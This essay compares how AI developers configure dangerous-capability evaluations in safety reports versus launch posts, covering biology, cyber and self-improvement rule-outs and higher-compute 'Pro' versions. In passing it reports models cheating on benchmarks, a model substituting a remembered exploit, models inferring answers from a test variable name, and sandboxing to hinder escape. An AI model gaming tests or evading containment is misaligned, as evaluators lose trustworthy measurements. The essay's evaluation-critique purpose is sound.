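In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, but not CB-2 capabilities, so a higher score could still change the company's finding on CB-2. That threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can functionally replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

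Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified that model. The rule-out for Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1.

Its settings there were mostly strong. The experts who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with weapons generally used a helpful-only version with extended reasoning, web search and research tools. In an automated task, models had to predict how well RNA sequences work and design better ones. Each model got eight attempts, a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Anthropic then ran a second condition with two million tokens, 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. In a test on the protein shells of viruses, the model again had 24 hours and two million tokens, but no internet access.

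The model did well on the automated tasks. Its average on RNA design beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the average to beat the best human, so here too the result can depend on whether attempts are averaged or only the best is counted. A real team, though, would have to recognise which attempt was best. With the extra budget and the earlier reports, Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric.

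Anthropic calls these tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators, and it based the rule-out on what experts saw when they worked with the model, not on low scores. The experts saw few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, occasional misreadings of the literature, and lab plans with figures that turned out to be guesses. Biologists gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, and no expert rated it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

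The elicitation in those expert sessions therefore matters most, but it has a flaw. Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version showed these weaknesses more strongly than the released model does. Testers removed the refusals to see the model's full ability, and doing so may have made it worse at science. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1, and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. It also reports that better prompts and harnesses helped with some of the weaknesses, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

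Another exercise in the card supports the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists weren't world-leading and the task was benign, but the result is relevant because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise.

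*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. It objects that a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public version's price, may be too few for the RNA task. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. The two-million-token condition partly addresses this objection, but it also gave the model more time and earlier attempts to learn from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. The reviewers worry more that the decision to rule out CB-2 depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this risk.

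Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, and ruled it out for Mythos 5.1 largely because that model hadn't overcome the weaknesses of Mythos 5. In the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A few modest gains after an unclear judgement could together take a model across the threshold without any single comparison revealing it.

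Comparing models by capability can also overlook price. Because Claude Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, Anthropic ruled out its having crossed thresholds. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning on the condition that the model's being cheaper and faster didn't change the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises a running cost 40% below that of Opus 5 on typical work, so the same budget would cover about two-thirds more attempts.

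Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also changed the CB-2 threshold earlier in 2026, from significantly helping threat actors to replacing world-leading specialists, which is harder to reach. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the old wording. A harder threshold allows more under-elicitation before a rule-out becomes false, but here that margin came partly from changing the definition. In Anthropic's favour, it gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, so a mistaken rule-out would do less harm than if the model had only the standard ones.

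Anthropic's other important rule-out for Opus 5.5 depends less on test settings. The company says the model is far from replacing its research staff, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI. In the Mythos 5.1 card, however, Anthropic noted that its most concrete research tests had saturated and that it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to assess how much the model might speed up AI research. Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own, while METR says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

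## What launch posts and system cards show side by side

Launch posts and system cards can be compared directly for three OpenAI releases, o3-mini (January 2025), o3 (April 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). When OpenAI reported the same test in both, the system card's settings were about as strong as the launch post's, or stronger. But the tests OpenAI used to rule out AI self-improvement for Astra don't appear in the launch post, and the card leaves out many of the settings a reader would need to judge those tests.

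| Release and test | Launch settings and score | Safety settings and score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, SWE-bench Verified | High effort: 48.9% | High effort, OpenAI's in-house tool harness: 61% | Stronger in the safety report |
| o3, SWE-bench Verified | High effort, context of 256,000 tokens: 69.1% | Helpful-only version, in-house tool harness, average of four tries: 71% | Roughly matched |
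| Astra, ExploitBench | No production safeguards, best score at any effort: 100% | Results pooled over five attempts: 100%, even at the lowest effort tested | Matched |
| Astra, ExploitGym | No production safeguards, no time limit: 42.4% | No time limit, a cap on tokens, results plotted against tokens used | Matched |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's harness settings: 99.9% | Not one of the dangerous-capability tests | Cannot be told |
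| Astra, biology | Different tests, best score at any effort | Refusals counted as correct on some tests, effort not stated | Cannot be told |
| Astra, AI research and coding | Different tests, best score at any effort | Some time and hardware limits stated, effort not stated | Cannot be told |

All three releases in the table are OpenAI's, so it provides no evidence about Anthropic or Google. Some scores can't be compared even when both a launch post and a system card are available. For example, the coding test in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, so the result isn't comparable with a score on the whole benchmark.

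### Coding scores for o3-mini and o3

In its launch post for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported a score of 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. It also mentioned two other high-effort scores and referred readers to the system card for details. The model scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source harness, and 61% with an in-house tool harness that OpenAI describes as "representing maximum capability elicitation". The Decoder also reported the 61% figure. Changing the harness moved the score by 22 points, and OpenAI used the highest score for the safety report and a lower one for the headline.

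OpenAI doesn't explain this choice. Fairness to the older models in the launch chart could explain only part of it. OpenAI had tested those models with Agentless, so a score from the new harness would have given o3-mini an unfair advantage, but the 48.9% isn't the Agentless score either, and the post doesn't identify the harness used. A later OpenAI chart lists 49.3%, the model's fourth published score on the benchmark.

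The 61% is a counterexample to the idea that developers save their best elicitation for marketing. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and it rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy. A stronger coding result could only have pushed that rating up. OpenAI also tested hacking ability with fairly generous settings. According to the o3-mini card, the model got 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each attempt. It solved 21% of the professional-level challenges, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk Low.

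For o3, the two coding scores are close. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the launch post that o3 had set a new record on SWE-bench Verified without a custom harness. It used high effort and a context of 256,000 tokens, which it says added less than 1% for o3 and about 3% for o4-mini. Beebom reported the score as 69.1%. In the system card, OpenAI gave 71% for the helpful-only version, averaged over four tries per task.

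The 1.9-point difference is about nine of the 477 tasks, which could easily be chance. Removing the refusals probably didn't help much on ordinary coding tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the effort level or the context limit for the card's result, so the settings may have differed, but nothing suggests that the card's were weaker.

In the launch post, OpenAI reported results with browsing on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, even though some of the answers are online. It blocked websites where it had caught models cheating, had a reasoning model read every attempt, and counted any suspicious attempt as wrong. But for the hacking challenges and PaperBench in the system card, OpenAI published only the results without browsing.

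OpenAI therefore had a way to allow browsing while limiting cheating, but didn't use it for these two safety tests. The method might not have worked for PaperBench, since almost any page about one of its papers could contain hints. It looks more feasible for hacking challenges, because a monitor could detect a published solution much as it detected a leaked exam answer. OpenAI did allow browsing in another safety test, the freelance programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, then checked by hand and found that the models hadn't looked up solutions.

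The SWE-Lancer results also include a clear case of under-elicitation. In some tasks, the model chooses the best of several proposals for fixing a problem. OpenAI noticed that o4-mini often failed these tasks because it didn't follow the required answer format, and wrote that further elicitation might improve the score. It still published the low score in the system card as part of its evidence that o4-mini was below the High threshold for self-improvement. The effect on that conclusion was probably small, since OpenAI relied on several other tests, but this is the kind of mundane failure that Stein-Perlman complained about.

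### GPT-6 Astra's launch settings

Under the results in Astra's launch post, OpenAI notes that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". In other words, if it ran a test at several effort levels, it published the highest score. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, because customers can choose the effort too. But the best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose the model's true score is the same at five effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of two points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That hardly affects a large lead, but Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding benchmark DeepSWE was only 0.3 points. (If OpenAI chose the rivals' scores in the same way, they would be inflated too.)

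The harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, and says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness. That harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like figure. The foundation obtained the 99.9% on a second harness, with features that OpenAI designed for managing context during long tasks.

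A customer who uses OpenAI's software may well benefit from the company's context management, so 99.9% is a defensible claim about the product, but it is a poor basis for comparing models. OpenAI's table lists it beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which matches the score ARC Prize published for that model in July. It is probably fairer to compare Astra's 62.7% with that 30.2%, and Astra's score is still about twice as high.

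The 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter for this model, though nobody can just add it to a safety score, because ARC-AGI-3 isn't a dangerous-capability test. In the same post, OpenAI introduces a Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier work. The same feature could help an agent that spends hours debugging a research experiment. OpenAI doesn't mention it when describing the tests behind its self-improvement finding, so readers can't tell whether the model had it.

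A limit on the number of turns also affected one of the cyber results in the launch post. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Sol's score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, which real customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. When Sol ran into fewer limits at similar settings, it scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's lead from about seven times Sol's score to about 3.4 times. The launch post is more informative here than the system card, whose text describes the same test without mentioning the turn limit.

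OpenAI also advertised cyber abilities that most customers can't use. It ran ExploitBench and the related ExploitGym without production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completes 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks under the ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a configuration with fewer restrictions for authorised security work. OpenAI is open about this in the launch post, but the advertised score of 100% describes a model that ordinary subscribers won't encounter, and it is more useful in a safety report than in an advertisement.

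### Strong settings in Astra's cyber tests

The cyber part of the system card uses the same benchmarks as the launch post, and the settings match where they can be compared. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps. It counts a step as achieved if any of the five attempts achieved it, and a flaw as completely solved if any attempt gained full control. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested, so more effort couldn't have raised the result.

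The score may be too high. OpenAI suspects Astra had seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. This is one reason OpenAI built the version with recent flaws.

ExploitGym is harder, with 869 challenges and no credit for partial success. OpenAI removed the time limit for the tests reported in both documents, and says in the launch post that this made little difference because the models are fast. For the system card tests, it also kept the environment offline to reduce cheating and make it harder for the model to escape. OpenAI published results for both one and four attempts at SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, in each document.

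In OpenAI's most demanding cyber tests, its experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness at "Ultra" effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of the model working on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research.

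Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

These tests mattered because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, without human help. A benchmark of known flaws can't establish that a model can do this. Irregular, an AI security company that tested Astra for OpenAI without public internet access, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI a weaker case that Astra was Critical.

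The subagents and web access don't necessarily explain the different results, because the two sets of tests also had different targets and Irregular may use "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. But OpenAI chose to run the stronger tests when a developer looking for a reason to stay below Critical could have stopped earlier, and the results pointed towards that more burdensome classification.

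### What OpenAI ruled out for Astra

OpenAI's launch post and system card use different biology tests, which makes their results harder to compare. The post includes scores on general life-science benchmarks, while the card reports tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon (the High threshold) or help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat (Critical). OpenAI treats Astra as High and concludes that it is not Critical.

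For the High threshold, OpenAI made sure that refusals couldn't hide the model's knowledge. Its tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions on things that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, well below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted all 16 refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons as correct, which raised the score to 90%. If OpenAI had dropped those 16 questions instead, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

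This is a cautious way to score the test, and it contributed to the stricter classification. But it differs from strong elicitation because it gives full credit for refused questions and does nothing about questions the model tried and got wrong. Higher effort or better tools might have helped the model answer those. On ProtocolQA, where the model has to fix errors in published lab protocols, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the 54% threshold. OpenAI doesn't state the effort level in its description of any of the four tests for High. The omission probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because Astra scored above the thresholds on the other three.

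Settings matter more for the Critical rule-out, where all four of OpenAI's current tests came out below their thresholds:

| Test | What the model predicts | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsids | How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | Not stated | 0.600 |
| SHP2 | How mutations change a protein's function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry | Which viruses enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
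| Phage evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear next | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On the last three tests, OpenAI ran both the release model and a helpful-only version. The two scored about the same, which suggests that refusals weren't lowering the release model's scores. The scores were also far from the thresholds, so slightly better settings probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. However, OpenAI had little evidence on which to base these thresholds. It calls them preliminary and set them using internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for phage evolution, a statistical baseline.

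Astra came closest to a threshold on the AAV test, where it fell 0.072 short. It had a computing environment, Python and web search, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, the effort level, or a limit on time or tokens. Anthropic did disclose the time and token limits in its own test of Mythos 5.1 on virus shells. Without comparable figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't judge whether a better-equipped Astra could have closed the gap. Even if it had, one result above a preliminary threshold wouldn't necessarily have made the model Critical.

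A low score alone isn't reassuring, as a test that OpenAI is retiring shows. The model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Astra scored 0.0%, while the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. Choosing one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so if the score is the share of correct answers, Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the task rather than what it knew. OpenAI says it had already planned to replace the test when it began testing Astra. It also found that some earlier versions of the model had guessed from a variable name in the test environment that there was only one right answer, which could have inflated their scores.

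Stronger settings seem most likely to matter for the AI self-improvement rule-out. In the main debugging test, the model has to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text. It also doesn't give the number of attempts or the effort level. If the threshold were 80%, one more solved bug would have put Astra above it.

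Two of the other self-improvement tests have settings that look weak for ruling out a dangerous capability. PostTrainBench gives a model ten hours to improve a small language model. OpenAI used a "Lite" version with five hours, one graphics processor and 12 of the full benchmark's model-task combinations. Five hours is fine for comparing Astra with Sol, but a company that wanted to automate its research would have no reason to stop then.

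The second is MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competitions. OpenAI first used a harness with extra test-time compute to produce a set of strong solutions. It then had models solve the problems without that harness and scored each solution by its rank among the strong ones. The score therefore shows how a model's solutions without the harness compare with solutions produced with it. Ruling out a dangerous capability also requires considering what the model could do with the harness.

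There may be a good reason for this. The strong solutions are the ones that score well on the competition's hidden test data, and if the harness used that data to select them, no real researcher could do the same. OpenAI doesn't explain how the harness chose its solutions or which model it used. OpenAI also made the test more generous by letting models submit up to three solutions and see how each one scored.

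OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods across its tests, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are only a lower bound on what the model could do. It doesn't specify which methods it used for each test. So the evidence that OpenAI tested Astra's research ability with weaker settings than it used for the launch is suggestive at best. The halved time limit and the missing harness did restrict the model, but the launch post gives no scores on the same tests for comparison.

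### Settings that none of three reports gave in full

Omissions like these were common in earlier safety reports too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each chemical and biological benchmark against STREAM, a 28-item checklist they had helped write. Usually two of them graded a benchmark independently, then all three discussed the results and sent them to the companies for comment.

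The amount of detail disclosed varied a lot, even within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Each company included some useful details that the others left out, but none fully described how it had elicited the model's performance on any test or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

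One of the study's examples shows how an apparently minor test setting can hide progress. OpenAI's card for o3 included a virology test in which the model chose one answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which had created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may have hidden the difference. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it at the time, but OpenAI did use the harder format for Astra.

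Matching settings also matters for comparisons with people. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six benchmarks but gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published studies and found that the model beat experts on three of the benchmarks and plausibly matched them on the others. They point out that on the virology test, the experts answered in the harder format and the model in the easier one, so that comparison favors the model.

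A score below a threshold is hard to interpret without the elicitation details. Suppose a model scores 45% on a test with a threshold of 54%. If the developer made one attempt at low effort with no tools, stronger settings might well raise the score above the threshold. If the developer used maximum effort, web access and the best of many attempts, there is much less room for improvement. An outsider who sees only the 45% can't tell which settings were used. Critics therefore can't show that the launch tests used stronger settings, and the developer can't use the score to rebut the claim. Comparisons over time have the same weakness, because a higher score may come from a better model or from a change in testing.

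Partial disclosure can also be confusing. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reports how often models completed simple biology tasks on a computer, such as finding a virus's genetic sequence online, and describes each figure as a success rate over ten attempts. Several of the figures are 17%, 83% or 92%, which are impossible with ten attempts. OpenAI also labels them as pass@10, which would count a single task as fully passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The figures fit 6 or 12 attempts better, but readers can't confirm that.

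Errors in settings, like the one Anthropic corrected in its Opus 4.8 card, are even harder for outsiders to detect. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI changed the model's scores on its HealthBench medical tests because it had used the wrong settings in the original runs. These tests don't relate to any danger threshold.

The study covers three reports from one spring, in a single area of risk, and acknowledges that reasonable people could grade some items differently. It also mentions an impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, which Astra's card partly supports. OpenAI now gives a numerical threshold for each of its current biology tests and explains how it treats refusals. It often gives the number of attempts for the cyber tests, and it gives the effort level and the number of subagents for the expert-led ones.

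It discloses less about AI self-improvement, where it concluded that Astra was below the threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Either reason could apply to the design of a harness, but it's harder to see how an attacker or a competitor would benefit from knowing the effort level and the number of attempts in a debugging test.

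## Whether tests of a base model cover its higher-compute version

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power on each question, but it has mostly run its safety tests on the ordinary versions. This is the best-documented case of a developer advertising one configuration and testing another for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI argues that both versions run the same underlying model, so tests of one largely cover the other. This argument is fairly strong for hacking, where OpenAI already gave the ordinary models many attempts. It is weaker for biology, where GPT-5.5 Pro passed an expert baseline that the ordinary GPT-5.5 did not. OpenAI has published little to support the argument for AI research.

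Google and xAI sell similar versions, called Deep Think and Grok Heavy, but OpenAI's record is no guide to how those companies test them.

### From o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it said the product "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to the o3 system card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, he wrote, it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's safety policy relies heavily on test results and that o3-pro's results were presumably different from o3's, so he wanted to see "o3-pro on those charts".

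The complaint is stronger for o3-pro than for most later Pro versions because OpenAI had not yet placed o3 at the High level for biology. It had described its models as "on the cusp" of that level, so a somewhat higher score could have changed which safeguards o3-pro needed.

OpenAI changed its approach two months later, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company generally relied on the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies", but it measured the Pro setting on biology because parallel compute can raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold. Both reasons applied to o3-pro as well. OpenAI also decided to treat GPT-5 as High for biology with or without parallel compute, so a high Pro score would not have changed the safeguards unless it pointed to the Critical level.

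In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro. It published Pro's scores on several capability benchmarks and offered Pro to people who want "maximum performance on complex tasks". The safety report released the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), covers Thinking, the ordinary version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still treats the base model's results as a proxy for Pro's, but widens the exception. OpenAI now tests Pro separately where it judges that the higher-compute setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". The card reports Pro's results on two biology tests and one hacking benchmark, and explains why OpenAI skipped another hacking test.

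This rule makes sense if OpenAI can predict where extra compute will matter. But OpenAI has to make that prediction before running the test, and if it decides not to test, nobody outside the company can find out whether the prediction was right.

### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

Parv Mahajan and Andy Wang were evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and wanted to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, used GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and spent about $6,000. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench with questions about figures from scientific papers, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. When Mahajan and Wang looked for an official result to check theirs against, they found that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro.

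In March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, they guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model in the world at dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons, for at least two months. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025, and they thought Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to surpass it. They said the public had no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro during that time.

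Mahajan and Wang considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also screen its users' requests. They were more worried that researchers would misjudge what the best systems could do.

They later corrected their post after readers told them that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that others had already objected to it. They also learned that Pro is probably not a separate model but software that runs the ordinary one several times. They still recommended that a small independent team test such versions after release. OpenAI had found with GPT-5 that Pro sometimes needs its own tests, and outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro also needed them or whether OpenAI had already run them privately.

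The correction weakens their original claim that OpenAI had released an untested model, but not the claim that it had released an untested configuration. The Fig-QA score is weak evidence of danger, because reading figures is useful to a biologist but very different from planning a weapon. The comparison with Opus 4.6 also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools. Mahajan and Wang described Pro's advantage only as "quite a high uplift", so readers can't tell how much of the 78.3% came from the extra compute.

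The accidental $6,000 bill, though painful for two researchers, gives a rough idea of what it costs to test a Pro version. That is a small sum for a company preparing to release a flagship model.

### When the proxy argument works

OpenAI has stated its conclusion but not its reasoning, which is probably as follows. A Pro version runs the ordinary model several times on one question, so users can roughly copy it by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. The ordinary model is therefore safe to release only if it stays safe when people use it this way. If the safety tests show that it does, they also cover Pro.

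A home-made copy of the higher-compute version is probably somewhat worse than OpenAI's own. OpenAI doesn't give users the model's raw reasoning, so the model that chooses among the answers gets only the final answers, plus a summary of the reasoning behind each if the user asks for one. The tests therefore need to allow for an attacker whose tools are at least as good as OpenAI's own product.

Whether they do depends largely on how they count attempts. Suppose Pro follows m lines of reasoning, each of which succeeds independently with probability p. If at least one line succeeds, Pro picks a successful one with probability s. Its chance of returning a correct answer is then

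s × (1 − (1 − p)^m)

If Pro follows m independent lines of reasoning, each with the ordinary model's chance p of success, its chance of giving a successful answer is at most 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is the ordinary model's pass@m. So if OpenAI scores the ordinary model by pass@12, and Pro follows no more than 12 lines, a single Pro answer can't be expected to beat the ordinary model's score. For example, if p is 5%, the ordinary model gets 46% under pass@12, and a Pro version with eight lines gets at most 34%, even if it always recognises a success.

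The bound no longer holds if the attacker can ask Pro several times. Asking the eight-line version twelve times produces 96 lines of reasoning. If Pro picks a successful line half the time when there is one, the chance that at least one of its twelve answers is correct is about 89%, nearly twice the ordinary model's 46%. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the attacker uses eight times as much computing power. The same attacker could do even better by asking the ordinary model 96 times, provided they could recognise the right answer. So the weakness here is that twelve attempts are few for a determined attacker, with or without Pro.

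The formula also holds only if Pro chooses among finished answers. If Pro instead combines parts of several lines of reasoning into an answer that none of them contained, it can solve problems that the ordinary model would fail on every separate attempt. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards that Pro uses parallel test-time compute, but doesn't say how many lines it runs or how it combines them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a given test of the ordinary model was generous enough to cover Pro.

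If the test allowed only one attempt, there is no such bound, because Pro could score far above the ordinary model by making more attempts and selecting a successful one.

For tests of refusals, it isn't even clear whether Pro would be safer or less safe than GPT-5's ordinary reasoning model. The ordinary model gave a safe response to 99.5% of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime. If each of eight independent lines had a 0.5% chance of complying, there would be a 3.9% chance that at least one did. The lines are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a good jailbreak tends to work repeatedly. Pro would be less safe than the ordinary model if its software selected the most helpful answer, and safer if it selected the most common one. OpenAI makes its strong-proxies statement in the part of the GPT-5 card that covers tests of this kind, but gives no data there on how Pro behaves.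 OpenAI's separate classifiers provide some protection against a mistake here.

### Hacking tests that already allowed many attempts

The proxy argument is strongest in cybersecurity. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored capture-the-flag challenges by pass@12, as it had for o3, and had the model attack five simulated networks, 30 times each. Without hints, the ordinary reasoning model failed in all 150 attacks, which supported OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5 was below the High level for cyber risk. OpenAI also ran all its dangerous-capability tests at the model's highest trained verbosity, above the "high" setting available to software developers.

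Results from a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, make the conclusion a bit less secure. In the same tests, it broke into one of the networks in 2 of its 30 attempts, and with hints it became the first model to solve another. OpenAI thought it probably did better than the larger model because the larger model typically produced shorter solutions. If so, the smaller model did better by doing more work, which is also what a Pro version gets a model to do. OpenAI still judged the smaller model's results to be well short of significant cyber risk, because the network it solved without hints required little skill.

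By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI was already treating its models as High for cyber risk, so the remaining question was whether they had reached Critical. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, ran GPT-5.4 Thinking at its "xhigh" reasoning effort, with up to 1,000 turns per challenge. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the model succeeded in 11% of attempts on average but solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once. If a Pro version were good at recognising its own successes, it could close much of the gap between those two rates without any ability that the tests had missed. OpenAI published both figures, so readers can estimate roughly how much a Pro version could improve in this way.

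OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for the Critical level with VulnLMP, an evaluation much larger in scale than a Pro query. The model looked for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. The harness ran many lines of investigation in parallel, some campaigns lasted days, and separate checks tested whether apparent exploits worked. People supervised and redirected some of the campaigns. GPT-5.5 found credible memory flaws but never produced a complete working exploit.

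OpenAI doesn't give the number of parallel lines or the total computing power, but a multi-day campaign is almost certainly a larger effort than one Pro answer, so the test covers GPT-5.5 Pro well. OpenAI also found that the main bottleneck was the model's judgement about which leads to pursue, not the breadth of search, which suggests that more parallel lines would not have helped much. Pro's software has to choose among lines of reasoning, so it might help a little with that judgement, but probably not enough to replace days of supervised work.

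OpenAI had a good reason not to test Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges, because the ordinary GPT-5.5 had already scored so high that Pro had almost no room to do better. On the simulated networks, GPT-5.5 solved 14 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, OpenAI instead averages single attempts because it wants to know whether a model can succeed consistently. Repeated attempts could expose an attacker to systems that look for large-scale attacks. The ordinary version's score doesn't limit Pro's score here, and OpenAI did run Pro on this test. Both versions scored slightly higher than earlier models.

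### Biology scores with and without Pro

The GPT-5.5 card contains the most direct evidence on the proxy rule, because OpenAI published results for both versions:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the consensus of experts |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% |
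| CVE-Bench | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models | None given in the text |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Saturated | Not run | None given in the text |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Pro narrowly beat the experts, while the base model did not beat them. If the test had 60 questions, as it did for Astra, Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than it needed to match the experts. With so few questions, the standard error is about five percentage points, so Pro's true ability could easily be above or below the experts' score.

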